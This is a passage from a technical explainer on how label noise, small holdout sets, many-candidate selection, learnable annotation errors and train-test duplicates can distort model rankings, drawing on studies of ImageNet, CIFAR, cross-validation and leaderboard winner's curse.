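| Balanced accuracy | 80.0% | 64.6% | 91.7% | 70.3% |

Accuracy and balanced accuracy rank the two filters in opposite orders, but each ranks them the same way on noisy labels as on true ones. The ranking by F1 reverses. The recall of both filters falls by about half, because the number of messages labelled "spam" nearly doubles and most of the added ones look like legitimate mail. The cautious filter's precision falls from 100% to 90%, while the eager filter's falls only from 60% to 58%, so the cautious filter's lead in precision shrinks from 40 percentage points to 32.

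Label noise does not always reverse a ranking by F1. In the example with a 40% error rate on class 1, the robust model has the higher F1 for class 1 on both the true labels (88.4% to 72.7%) and the noisy ones (65.1% to 57.6%). But F1 is not guaranteed to preserve the ranking in general. In *Multiclass Learning from Noisy Labels for Non-decomposable Performance Measures*, Zhang and Agarwal (2024) explain that scores of this kind are not averages of a loss on individual examples, so a mistake's effect on the score is not fixed. They designed training algorithms that correct for class-conditional noise when optimising a version of F1 and similar scores. Menon and colleagues also optimise F1 by first using the noise rates to recover the true error rates.

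Menon and colleagues describe a score, which they credit to Lee and Liu (2003), that a developer can use without an estimate of the noise rates. It applies when annotators miss some positive examples at random but never label a negative example as positive. The score is recall squared, divided by the share of all examples that the model flags. Under these conditions, the examples labeled positive are a random sample of the truly positive examples, so recall does not change. The share of flagged examples does not depend on the labels. The score is therefore the same on noisy labels as on true ones.

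## Chance reversals from small holdout sets and many candidates

Symmetric label noise preserves the ranking of models on average, but it makes chance reversals more likely in a holdout set of limited size. Comparing many candidates also makes chance reversals more likely.

### Two models and 1,000 examples

Suppose two models have true accuracies of 90% and 88% on a two-class task and disagree on 10% of examples. Where they agree, both match the recorded label or neither does, so only about 100 examples in a holdout set of 1,000 affect the ranking. With correct labels, the better model is right on about 60 of these and the other on about 40, a lead of 20 examples, or 2 percentage points.

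If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, the better model matches about 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2 = 56 of the 100 labels and the other matches 44, so the lead falls from 20 matches to 12. Symmetric noise at rate r multiplies the expected lead by 1 − 2r, the same multiplier as in Toner and Storkey's formula for two classes.

The sampling error hardly changes. If d is the share of examples on which the models disagree, g the expected gap and N the number of examples, then

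standard error of the gap = √((d − g²)/N)

The labels do not affect d, and g² is tiny compared with d, so the standard error is about 1 point at every noise rate. The table shows the consequences for the two models, calculated with the normal approximation and with ties broken by a coin toss.

| Noise rate | Expected gap | Chance of choosing the worse model | Examples needed to do as well as 1,000 correct labels |
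|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 points | 2.3% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1.6 points | 5.5% | 1,600 |
| 20% | 1.2 points | 11.5% | 2,800 |
| 30% | 0.8 points | 21.2% | 6,300 |
| 40% | 0.4 points | 34.5% | 25,000 |

Label noise at rate r shrinks the gap between models to 1 − 2r times its original size, and the standard error falls with the square root of N. Detecting the smaller gap equally reliably therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many examples, as the last column shows. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

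Models that disagree more often are harder to rank. If the two models never made the same mistake, they would disagree on 22% of examples, and the chance of choosing the worse one would be 9% with correct labels, 21% with 20% label noise, and 39% with 40% label noise.

Random label noise is less likely to reverse a ranking when there are more classes. With ten classes, a random wrong label rarely matches the wrong class that a model predicted. If one of the two models is right wherever they disagree, 20% noise raises the chance of choosing the worse model to only about 4%, and about 1,400 examples are enough to offset that increase.

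### How many noisy labels equal one correct label

Lam and Stork ask how many noisy test labels give, on average, as much information as one correct label when measuring a single classifier's error. They assume that the labeller's error rate is known and that the labeller's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. As Su explains, they estimate the classifier's true error from its apparent error and examine how the variance of the estimate depends on the labeller's error rate and the number of examples.

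For two classes, the estimate is the apparent error minus r, divided by 1 − 2r. The division magnifies the sampling error along with the signal. If e is the classifier's true error, comparing the variances with and without noise gives

noisy labels per correct label = 1 + r(1 − r)/[e(1 − e)(1 − 2r)²]

For a classifier with a 10% error rate, one correct label is worth about 1.7 noisy labels at 5% noise and 5.9 at 20%. Lam and Stork call this number "surprisingly low" for realistic rates, but it is much higher for very accurate classifiers. At 5% noise and a true error rate of 1%, one correct label is worth 6.9 noisy ones, because most of the apparent errors are labelling mistakes.

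Label noise raises the number of labels needed to rank two models by a smaller factor than the number needed to measure one model's error rate. At 20% noise, ranking takes 2.8 times as many labels as it would with clean labels, while measuring a classifier with a 10% error rate takes 5.9 times as many. Ranking is less affected because a wrong label on an example where the models agree changes both scores equally, so the gap between them stays the same.

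The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that a classifier's mistakes are independent of the label errors. Suppose a classifier has an apparent error of 14% and 5% of the labels are wrong. If the assumption holds, its true error is (14 − 5)/0.9 = 10%. Otherwise, its true error on those examples could be anywhere from 9% to 19%. It is 9% if the classifier matches none of the wrong labels, because 5 of the 14 points of apparent error are then correct answers. It is 19% if the classifier matches all of them, because another 5 points of mistakes are then counted as correct. For a rival with an apparent error of 15.8%, the estimate under independence is 12%, and the range is 10.8% to 20.8%. The two ranges mostly overlap, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not narrow them.

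### The luckiest of many candidates

Developers seldom stop at two models, and the more they compare, the more luck inflates the highest score.

If all candidates are equally good and each pair disagrees on 10% of 1,000 examples, the highest score will exceed the typical one through luck alone, by about 0.4 points with two candidates, 1.1 with ten, 1.8 with 100 and 2.3 with 1,000. The excess grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, but with 100 candidates it is nearly as large as the 2-point difference between the models in the earlier example.

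Now suppose one candidate has a true accuracy of 90% and all the others 88%, again with 10% disagreement between each pair. The table shows the approximate chance that the best model gets the highest score.

| Number of candidates | Correct labels | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 89% | 66% |
| 10 | 88% | 58% | 22% |
| 100 | 62% | 23% | 4% |

With 100 candidates and 20% noise, the developer usually misses the best model. The selection regret in this example is at most 2 points, however, because every other model is at least 88% accurate. Chance causes more regret when the candidates include many poor models or when the holdout set is small.

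Rao, Fung and Rosales tested an extreme case in *On the Dangers of Cross-Validation*. They generated 100 examples and randomly assigned each to one of two classes, which is the same as symmetric noise at 50%. Every model has a true accuracy of 50% on such data. They scored the candidates by leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains a model on all the examples but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every example.

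| Number of candidates | Best cross-validation accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.9% | 50% |
| 100 | 69.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 74.8% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 79.6% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 83.2% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 85.6% | 50% |

The figures up to 10,000 candidates are averages of 500 trials, while the last comes from a single trial. All are higher than independent guessing on 100 fresh examples would produce, where the best of 1,000 guessers would get about 66%. The tests in leave-one-out cross-validation share almost all their training data, so their results are not independent and the scores can vary more widely. The overestimate was largest for small datasets with many features.

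### When a higher validation error is better

A separate test set scores the winner fairly, but the developer may still have chosen the wrong model. Ng (1997), in *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data*, argues that when there are many candidates and noise has corrupted some of the validation data, a model with a higher validation error can be a better choice than the one with the lowest.

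In a two-class validation set like the earlier one, with 100 examples and 20 wrong labels, a perfect model always matches exactly 80 labels, so any model that scores higher must be imperfect. A model with 90% true accuracy whose mistakes fall at random matches 74 labels on average, but about 1.1% of the time it matches more than 80, outranking the perfect model.

Suppose a randomised training procedure produces a perfect model one time in ten and a model with 90% accuracy otherwise. A developer runs it n times and keeps the model with the highest validation score. The table assumes that ties go to a perfect model.

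| Models compared (n) | Expected true accuracy of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% |
| 5 | 93.9% |
| 10 | 95.9% |
| 20 | 97.2% |
| 50 | 96.0% |
| 100 | 93.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% |

At first, adding candidates helps because the list is more likely to include a perfect model. After about 20, the greater danger is that a weaker model will match more than 80 labels by luck. Among 1,000 candidates, about ten weaker models do so, and one of them almost certainly wins, even though the list includes about 100 perfect models. With correct labels, no weaker model could outscore a perfect one, because every perfect model would score 100.

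According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), Ng attributes the problem to the variance of the validation error and to how a model's likely true error changes with its observed validation error. If the likely true error always rose with the validation error, the model with the lowest validation error would be the best choice, however noisy that error was. In the example, the relation reverses at a validation error of 20%, which is the noise rate.

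Ng's algorithm, LOOCVCV, looks for the point at which further comparison starts to do harm. It estimates the true error of the best of n models for different values of n, using a leave-one-out procedure on the validation set itself:

1. Set aside one validation example.
2. Find which model would win among n candidates on the remaining validation examples.
3. Check that winner's prediction on the example set aside.
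4. Repeat for every validation example and average the results, then compare the averages for different n.

This needs no retraining, because the models' predictions on the validation examples are already available. It also doesn't require drawing many random groups of n models, since the ranking of all the models determines how likely each is to rank first in a random group.

The best value of n shows how far up the ranking the developer should go. The best of n models drawn at random from a list of K is, on average, in position (K + 1)/(n + 1). With 1,000 candidates and n = 20, that is about 48th place, behind dozens of models with lower validation error.

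The example set aside may be mislabelled, but the method still works if the errors are random. In the case above, the winner among 20 models would match that example's label about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the winner among 1,000, so the comparison still favours the smaller group. The method would fail if the models had learned the labellers' errors, because a winner that reproduces those errors on the other examples would also reproduce them on the one set aside.

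Ng tested LOOCVCV in one domain, where it consistently beat choosing the model with the lowest validation error, even with reasonably large validation sets. That is narrow evidence for a general rule. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* reports that LOOCVCV also beat this usual method on noisy synthetic data, but could be too cautious when there was less noise. With less noise, more of the top-ranked models are actually good, so a developer who picks a lower-ranked one loses accuracy.

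### Overfitting the selection score

Many developers adjust a model's hyperparameters, the settings that training leaves fixed, and use each validation score to choose the next candidate. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, show that this search can overfit the validation score, much as training can overfit the training set.

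They generated data with two overlapping classes, for which the best possible classifier has an error rate of about 12.4%. Their model was a kernel ridge regression classifier, which bases its predictions on the similarity between examples. It had one hyperparameter for each of the two input features and another that limited its flexibility. When they trained it on 4,096 examples and tuned it to minimise the true test error, its error rate was 12.5%, so the model itself was suitable for the task.

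Cawley and Talbot then drew 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each. On each dataset, they tuned the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the error in four-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into four parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other three. The average cross-validation error fell at every step. The average true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the tuning began to fit chance features of the 64 examples. For at least one dataset, the rise was quite large.

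These data had no annotation errors, and the effect appeared with only three hyperparameters. Symmetric label noise should make it worse, because it shrinks the real differences between settings but leaves the chance differences about as large.

Cawley and Talbot explain the result by splitting the expected squared error of a selection score into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

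Bias is the average difference between the score and the model's true performance. Variance measures how much the score changes from one sample to another. A bias that is the same for every candidate doesn't harm selection, because the best candidate still has the best expected score. Variance does harm selection, because it gives some candidates misleadingly high scores by chance, and a thorough search will find them. Many researchers recommend leave-one-out cross-validation because it is almost unbiased, but Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance is at least as important for choosing a model.

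Cawley and Talbot (2010) ran tests on 13 benchmark datasets and concluded that the effects of overfitting during model selection are often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. A researcher who tunes one algorithm more thoroughly than another may therefore mistake the effect of tuning for a difference between the algorithms. To avoid this, they recommend repeating the whole selection process for each new sample of data and measuring the result on examples not used in that process.

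### One split or many

With a single split into training and validation data, the ranking also depends partly on chance, because a different split might have put a different model first. *Cross-Validation with Confidence* (2017) warns that a lower test error can come from the random choice of test examples "instead of a truly superior fit".

Averaging scores over repeated random splits reduces this luck. K-fold cross-validation does so more systematically. It divides the data into k parts, or folds, and tests on each fold in turn after training on the others, so each example counts exactly once in the final score.

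Suppose a developer has 5,000 labelled examples with 20% symmetric noise. If they reserve a single set of 1,000 for validation, they have an 11.5% chance of choosing the worse of the two models in the first example. Five-fold cross-validation tests on all 5,000 and could reduce that chance to about 0.4%. At 40% noise, the chance could fall from 34.5% to about 19%. These reductions are best cases because they assume the folds are independent, but any two of the five training sets share three-quarters of their examples. Cross-validation also requires five rounds of training, and it compares training methods rather than individual trained models.

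Experiments on tuning agree with the direction of this calculation. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* describes a comparison in which ten-fold cross-validation led to less overfitting of the validation score than a single holdout set. Larger validation sets also reduced the overfitting caused by picking the best score, but some could remain when the search used earlier scores to choose later candidates. Bayesian optimisation, which searches this way, overfitted more than random search but still found models that performed slightly better on separate test data.

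More folds do not guarantee the right choice, even with correct labels. *Cross-Validation with Confidence* cites theoretical work on simple linear models showing that cross-validation reliably identifies the correct model only if the ratio of training to test data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. Common software does nearly the opposite, training on nine parts of the data and testing on one. The experiment by Rao and colleagues also shows that cross-validation offers little protection when the dataset is small and the list of candidates is very long.

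Using more splits also cannot remove label errors that occur in every fold. In the earlier example where annotators miss 40% of class 1, each fold contains about the same proportion of errors, and the worse model has an expected lead of 4 points. Averaging over more folds brings the measured gap closer to that lead, so the developer chooses the worse model more consistently.

### The winner's curse on leaderboards

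Public leaderboards for language models compare many candidates on a limited number of tasks, so luck can affect their top places too. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *SOTA or Luck?*. They call the inflation of the top score the winner's curse, a term from auction research, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

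The main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. In a February 2026 snapshot, it ranked 173 entries, each a language model, often with added software that helps it work on the tasks. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%, and the next solved only two fewer tasks, scoring 78.8%.

Xu and colleagues used a form of the bootstrap to estimate how much of the top score was due to luck. The bootstrap imitates fresh samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. They drew 268 tasks from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked all the entries on this smaller set. From the winner's score on this set, they subtracted its score on all 500 tasks. The average difference over 5,000 draws measures how much a winner gains by being selected. They multiplied this average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because luck matters more on 268 tasks than on 500.

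Each bootstrap sample contained fewer than 500 tasks because entries near the top may be equally good. An ordinary bootstrap would treat the small differences in their observed scores as real, even though they may be due to chance. In a smaller sample, chance variation outweighs these differences, but large gaps remain visible.

The resulting adjustment of 0.90 points lowers the two leading scores to 78.3%. The size of the adjustment depends only on leaderboard position. For third place it was 0.60 points, so the lead over third place falls from 0.4 points to about 0.1. During 2025 the highest score on the benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points.

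The same draws show how uncertain the order is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues calculated a range of positions that covers at least 80% of the draws. The range for both leaders was first to sixth. They grouped entries into a tier if their ranges all shared at least one position, which put 13 of the 173 entries in the leading tier. With ranges that cover 95% of the draws, the leading tier grows to 24 entries.

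Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. Twelve benchmarks had more than one model in the leading tier. The largest adjustment was on a test of instruction following with 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models shared the leading tier. Halving the expected inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

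Xu and colleagues also checked the adjustment by ranking the models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points before the adjustment and 0.73 after it. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the adjustment reduced the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. They warn that the method can still leave some inflation, or correct too much, when the true differences are about as large as the sampling error.

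The study measures how the random choice of tasks affects the ranking, not how wrong labels affect it. Tests that reject correct solutions to a task do so in every draw that includes the task. An entry can therefore rank first in almost all draws and still lead because of errors in the benchmark.

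## Label errors that a model can learn

A larger holdout set reduces the effect of chance on a model's score, but not the effect of systematic labelling errors that also occur in the training data. A model can learn these errors in training and then get credit for repeating them on the holdout set.

Suppose a collection of photographs has two classes, dogs and wolves, and 5% of the photographs show huskies. Annotators label 80% of the huskies as wolves and make no other mistakes. One model classifies every husky as a dog. An overfitted model has learned the annotators' habit and classifies every husky as a wolf. The two models give the same answers on all other photographs, and 90% of those answers are right.

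| | Robust model | Overfitted model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| Noisy accuracy | 86.5% | 89.5% |

The overfitted model ranks first about 91% of the time with 100 holdout examples and practically always with 1,000. In the earlier rule, D is 1 point and E is 4, and more data only makes the estimate of the difference more precise.

### How the same mistakes reach both sets

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, shows how a labelling procedure can produce errors of this kind. Its makers typed class names into image search engines and paid online workers to check the results. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that each worker judged whether one proposed label, shown in isolation, was valid for the image, with instructions to ignore any other objects. Non-experts cannot be expected to tell apart all 24 terrier breeds in ImageNet, so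 the check was unlikely to catch a search result that showed the wrong breed.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", but a reverse image search led to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake is a sidewinder. The two species look almost identical to non-experts. If the image searches used to build ImageNet often returned sidewinders for the viper's name, the training set will contain the same error, and a model can learn it as easily as it learns anything else about snakes.

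Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ImageNet's training and validation images differ in distribution, so some labelling habits may be stronger in one set than in the other.

### Ten test sets checked by people

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* is the main study of such errors in real benchmarks. Northcutt and colleagues searched ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They first flagged suspicious examples with confident learning, an algorithm that compares a model's predicted probabilities with the recorded labels. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then checked the flagged examples. Each worker saw the example beside typical members of two classes, the recorded one and the one the model predicted, and chose one class, both or neither. Five workers judged each example, which counted as an error if fewer than three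 of them accepted the recorded label.

| Dataset | Content | Examples | Flagged | Errors among those checked | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 10,000 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 10,000 | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 29,780 | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
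| ImageNet | Photographs | 50,000 | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

The workers checked random samples of 2,500 flagged examples from QuickDraw and 1,000 from Amazon Reviews, and every flagged example from the other datasets. On average, about half of the flagged examples were errors, and the mean error rate across the ten datasets is 3.3%.

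Northcutt and colleagues call this a lower bound because nobody had checked the examples that the algorithm did not flag. To estimate how many errors it missed in ImageNet, they had experts review one flagged and one unflagged image from each class (66 classes had no flagged image). The experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with five seconds for the workers. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images, close to the workers' 42%, but also in 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of ImageNet's images were unflagged, the true error rate would be closer to 20% than to 6%.

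That figure uses a broad definition of error. In 9 of the 16 points, the experts accepted both the recorded label and another one, so the label was incomplete but not wrong. Without those cases, the experts' percentages imply an error rate of about 9% for the whole set. Volkov and colleagues estimate it at about 12%, including 3.8% of images that show no object from any ImageNet class.

### Which models match the wrong labels

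Northcutt and colleagues then took 34 ImageNet models that others had trained on the original labels and tested them on the 1,428 mislabelled images for which a majority of workers had agreed on the replacement label. The next table shows the results for some of these models. The models came from two software libraries, PyTorch and Keras, and the number in a ResNet or VGG model's name is its number of layers.

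| Model | Matches the original, wrong label | Matches the corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 6.5% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-34 (PyTorch) | 13.2% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-152 (PyTorch) | 15.3% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% | 66.8% |
| VGG-11 (PyTorch) | 13.0% | 70.4% |
| VGG-19 (PyTorch) | 13.0% | 72.3% |
| NASNet-large (Keras) | 19.6% | 66.3% |
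| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 11.1% | 59.0% |

NASNet-large, a big and accurate model, ranked first of the 34 models on the original labels of these images and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18 went from last place to first. None of the models had trained on these images, so they cannot have memorised the errors one by one. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that larger models had learned the systematic errors better than smaller ones, and they report the same trend among 13 models on CIFAR-10.

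The trend is less regular than it appears from those two models. Among the ResNets, deeper models match more wrong labels, but most of the difference is between ResNet-18 and all the others. VGG-19 matches no more wrong labels than VGG-11, and it matches slightly more corrected ones. AlexNet and two small SqueezeNet models rank near the bottom on both sets of labels because they are weak classifiers. The trend disappears when a prediction counts as correct if the label is among the model's five most probable answers.

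The CIFAR-10 evidence is weak. According to the paper's appendix, workers agreed on a replacement label for only 18 images. VGG-11 matched 12 of the corrected labels and VGG-19 matched 7. Even if VGG-11 was right on every image that VGG-19 got right, two equally good models would differ by five images by chance about one time in 16.

### Why the full rankings held

The order of the models changed among the mislabelled images, but it stayed the same on the complete benchmarks when Northcutt and colleagues removed or corrected the wrong labels. A developer who chose one of these models by its ordinary ImageNet score would therefore have made the same choice with the corrected labels.

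The 1,428 images make up 2.9% of the set, excluding images without an agreed label. Correcting them raises ResNet-18's accuracy by 2.2 points and NASNet-large's by 1.4. That difference, about 0.9 points, is the largest between any two of the 34 models, so corrections of this size could reorder only models that were nearly tied. NASNet-large leads ResNet-18 by more than ten points, so their order does not change.

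To simulate noisier datasets, Northcutt and colleagues randomly removed correctly labelled images, which raised the share of mislabelled ones. ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 on the corrected labels when that share rises from 2.9% to 9%. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 overtakes VGG-19 after a rise of about five points. In both cases the larger model still scores higher on the original labels, so a developer who relied on those labels would choose the worse model.

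The ResNet result seems to depend on which ResNet-50 is meant. For the lines to cross at 9%, ResNet-50 must lead ResNet-18 by only about 1.5 points on the other images if it is the Keras model, or 0.9 points if it is the PyTorch one. PyTorch publishes accuracies of about 69.8% and 76.1% for its two models, a lead of more than six points. The crossing at 9% therefore almost certainly involves the Keras version. For the two PyTorch models, the crossing point follows from simple arithmetic:

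crossing point = lead on other images / (lead on other images + deficit on mislabelled images)

With a lead of about 6.4 points and a deficit of 8.7, this gives 42%, and one of the other crossings in the paper is at 43%. Few datasets have that many wrong labels.

The simulation also keeps the models fixed while the share of label errors in the test set rises. In a real dataset with 9% errors, the training labels would be noisier too, and both models would have learned from them. The larger model might then have copied even more errors, or the errors might have been ones that neither model could learn.

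### The model that chose the images

The 1,428 images are not a random sample of ImageNet's errors. Northcutt and colleagues list a ResNet-50 as the model used to flag images, and its most probable class was the replacement label offered to the workers. An image could enter the set only if this prediction differed from the recorded label and the workers then agreed with the prediction.

Such a selection favours the flagging model and others like it. Suppose two equally good models each reject 80% of the wrong labels and give the right answer instead, independently of each other. If the first model flags the errors, it is right on every image in the resulting set, while the second is right on 80%. The set leaves out the errors that the first model had learned to repeat, so they do not lower its score. Human checks confirm that each correction is right, but they cannot recover the errors that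 the model did not flag.

This effect may explain part of the result. The flagging model should match almost none of the original labels in the set and almost all of the corrected ones. Neither ResNet-50 in the table comes close to this, which suggests that the flagging used another copy or different settings. ResNet-18 comes closest, and its lead of almost nine points over every other model may be due more to its similarity to the flagging model than to its size. The two ResNet-50s have the same design but differ by seven points on the corrected labels, so capacity alone cannot explain the ranking.

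Volkov and colleagues offer a better test because their annotators relabelled every image, whether or not a model had flagged it. The table covers images with a single valid label. The first three models learned from ImageNet's training labels. SigLIP2-g learned mainly by matching images to text, and the last two are general language models that accept images.

| Model | Accuracy where the old label was right | Accuracy where the old label was wrong |
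|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 96.9% | 35.6% |
| EffNet-L2 | 96.0% | 36.3% |
| EffNetV2 | 93.8% | 36.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 77.2% | 45.9% |

EVA-02 is 16 points more accurate than GPT-5.4 where the old labels were right and more than 10 points less accurate where they were wrong. EVA-02 probably learned ImageNet's errors along with its classes. Difficult images cannot explain the reversal, since they should hurt the weaker classifier at least as much. However, the new labels may introduce bias in the other direction, because the annotators could see suggestions from an image-and-text model and, in a later round of checks, from language models. These suggestions may have nudged the new labels towards the answers of similar systems.

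The new labels also reverse the order of two strong models. EffNetV2 leads SigLIP2-g 87.1% to 86.7% on the old labels but trails it 88.2% to 89.0% on the new ones. Part of the change comes from the new scoring rule, which accepts any valid label when an image shows several objects. But SigLIP2-g is ahead even on the single-label images whose old labels were right. EffNetV2's lead on the old labels must come from images where the old label was wrong, incomplete or one of two interchangeable names, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer".

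Northcutt and colleagues do not determine the cause of their result. Larger models may have fitted errors in the training labels, or their designers may have tuned them on validation labels with the same errors. Correcting the labels also makes the test data differ from the training data, and larger models may be more sensitive to that difference.

### A reversal with instance-dependent noise

An experiment with artificial errors can show whether learned mistakes are enough to reverse a ranking, because the true labels are known. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues ran one in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), using CIFAR10H, a version of CIFAR-10 with about 51 human labels per image. They trained two models on 10,000 images and evaluated them on 50,000, with 40% of the labels wrong in both sets.

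The first model used co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each picks the examples the other learns from, preferring those with plausible-looking labels. The second was self-supervised, learning first from images without labels and then from the noisy labels. Bernhardt and colleagues deliberately gave the second model less regularisation (constraints that discourage a model from fitting every detail of its data) and expected it to do worse under instance-dependent noise.

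To create that noise, they ran each image through an existing ResNet-50 and multiplied the resulting features by random weights, which gave every image its own probabilities of receiving each wrong label. They used the same weights in training and evaluation, so the errors followed a rule that a model could learn. The last column of the table shows the score each model would get if the errors had no pattern, calculated with the earlier formula for symmetric noise.

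| Noise | Model | True accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Noisy accuracy expected without a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Co-teaching | 73.3% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Instance-dependent | Co-teaching | 69.9% | 45.9% | 43.3% |
| Instance-dependent | Self-supervised | 65.8% | 46.5% | 41.0% |

Under symmetric noise, the formula fits almost exactly. The self-supervised model scored 48.9%, which corresponds to a true accuracy of about 80%, so it correctly ranked first on the noisy labels. Under instance-dependent noise, both models scored higher than the formula predicts, the co-teaching model by 2.7 points and the self-supervised model by 5.5. This larger excess put the self-supervised model ahead by 0.6 points, although its true accuracy is 4.1 points lower. Some of the extra points may come from correct predictions on images with reliable labels rather than from copied label errors, since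 either can raise a score measured on noisy labels.

A gap of 0.6 points is small enough that it could be due to chance. The earlier formula for the standard error uses the share of images on which exactly one of the two models matches the label. Bernhardt and colleagues do not report this share, but it would be about 32% if each model matched about 70% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones, and their matches were otherwise unrelated. The standard error would then be 0.25 points, and the gap would be about 2.2 times as large. Two models trained on the same images probably agree more often than this, which would make the standard error smaller.

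Bernhardt and colleagues also repeated the evaluation with three random draws of the noisy labels. The scores had standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.13 points, so redrawing the errors is very unlikely to change the order, and the reversal is probably real for these two models. Even if the models truly scored the same on the noisy labels, an evaluation using those labels would still miss a difference of four points.

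The experiment does not show how often this happens, because it compares only a single pair of models, one of them weakened on purpose, at a noise rate far above that of most benchmarks. The errors also depended on features from the same kind of network as the models under test, which probably made them easier to learn than most human mistakes.

### The same example on both sides of a split

A model can also repeat an error without learning a general rule, if the training and holdout sets contain nearly identical examples. Two photographs from one photo shoot may share a wrong label because one person labelled them together. A model that memorises the one in the training set will then match the wrong label on the one in the holdout set.

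In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) searched CIFAR's test images for near-duplicates in the training set. They trained a network to extract features from each image, matched each test image to the training image with the most similar features, and inspected the closest pairs by eye. About 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of the CIFAR-100 ones had duplicates, including a few within the test sets. On the CIFAR-10 test images with duplicates in the training set, a ResNet-110 model had an error rate of 0%, compared with 5.3% on the full test set. For CIFAR-100, the rates were 2.9% and 26.1%.

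Later audits found higher rates elsewhere:

| Data | Test examples with a copy or near-copy in training |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% |
| Worms (time series) | 13% |
| Crop (time series) | 16% |
| PowerCons (time series) | 37% |
| Brain-tumour scans, first collection | 28.8% |
| Brain-tumour scans, second collection | 65.7% |
| Chest X-rays, used as a control | 0% |

The time-series figures come from *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026), which counted only exact copies and found them in 17 of the 128 datasets in a standard archive. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports the figures for medical images. In the second collection of brain scans, 22.3% of the test images were byte-for-byte identical to a training image.

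Memorising correct labels also raises a model's test score, usually by more than memorising wrong ones does. For example, if 28.8% of the images in a test set have a twin with the same label and 5% of those labels are wrong, a model that would otherwise be 90% accurate gains about 2.7 points by memorising the correctly labelled twins. Memorising the wrong labels adds about 1.3 points but lowers the model's true accuracy on the test set, and neither gain carries over to new images.

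The effect on the ranking depends on whether some models memorise more than others. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images and retested six models. Error rates rose by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, but only two models swapped places, both on CIFAR-10, where they had been 0.01 points apart. All six had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. Barz and Denzler suspect that the duplicates put smaller models at a disadvantage, and that researchers may have left some good ones unpublished for that reason.

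*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) found a larger loss of accuracy in datasets of computer programs converted into images. Models classified 94% to 100% of the duplicated test images correctly. Removing duplicates lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 points on the four datasets with many of them, and made no measurable difference on the two with few or none. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that models memorise near-identical images as well as identical ones, which makes comparisons unfair when the models were trained on different datasets.

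*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), by contrast, reports that removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely changed the results. But the duplicates were in a separate pretraining dataset with its own labels, so a model could not have learned the test set's label errors from them.

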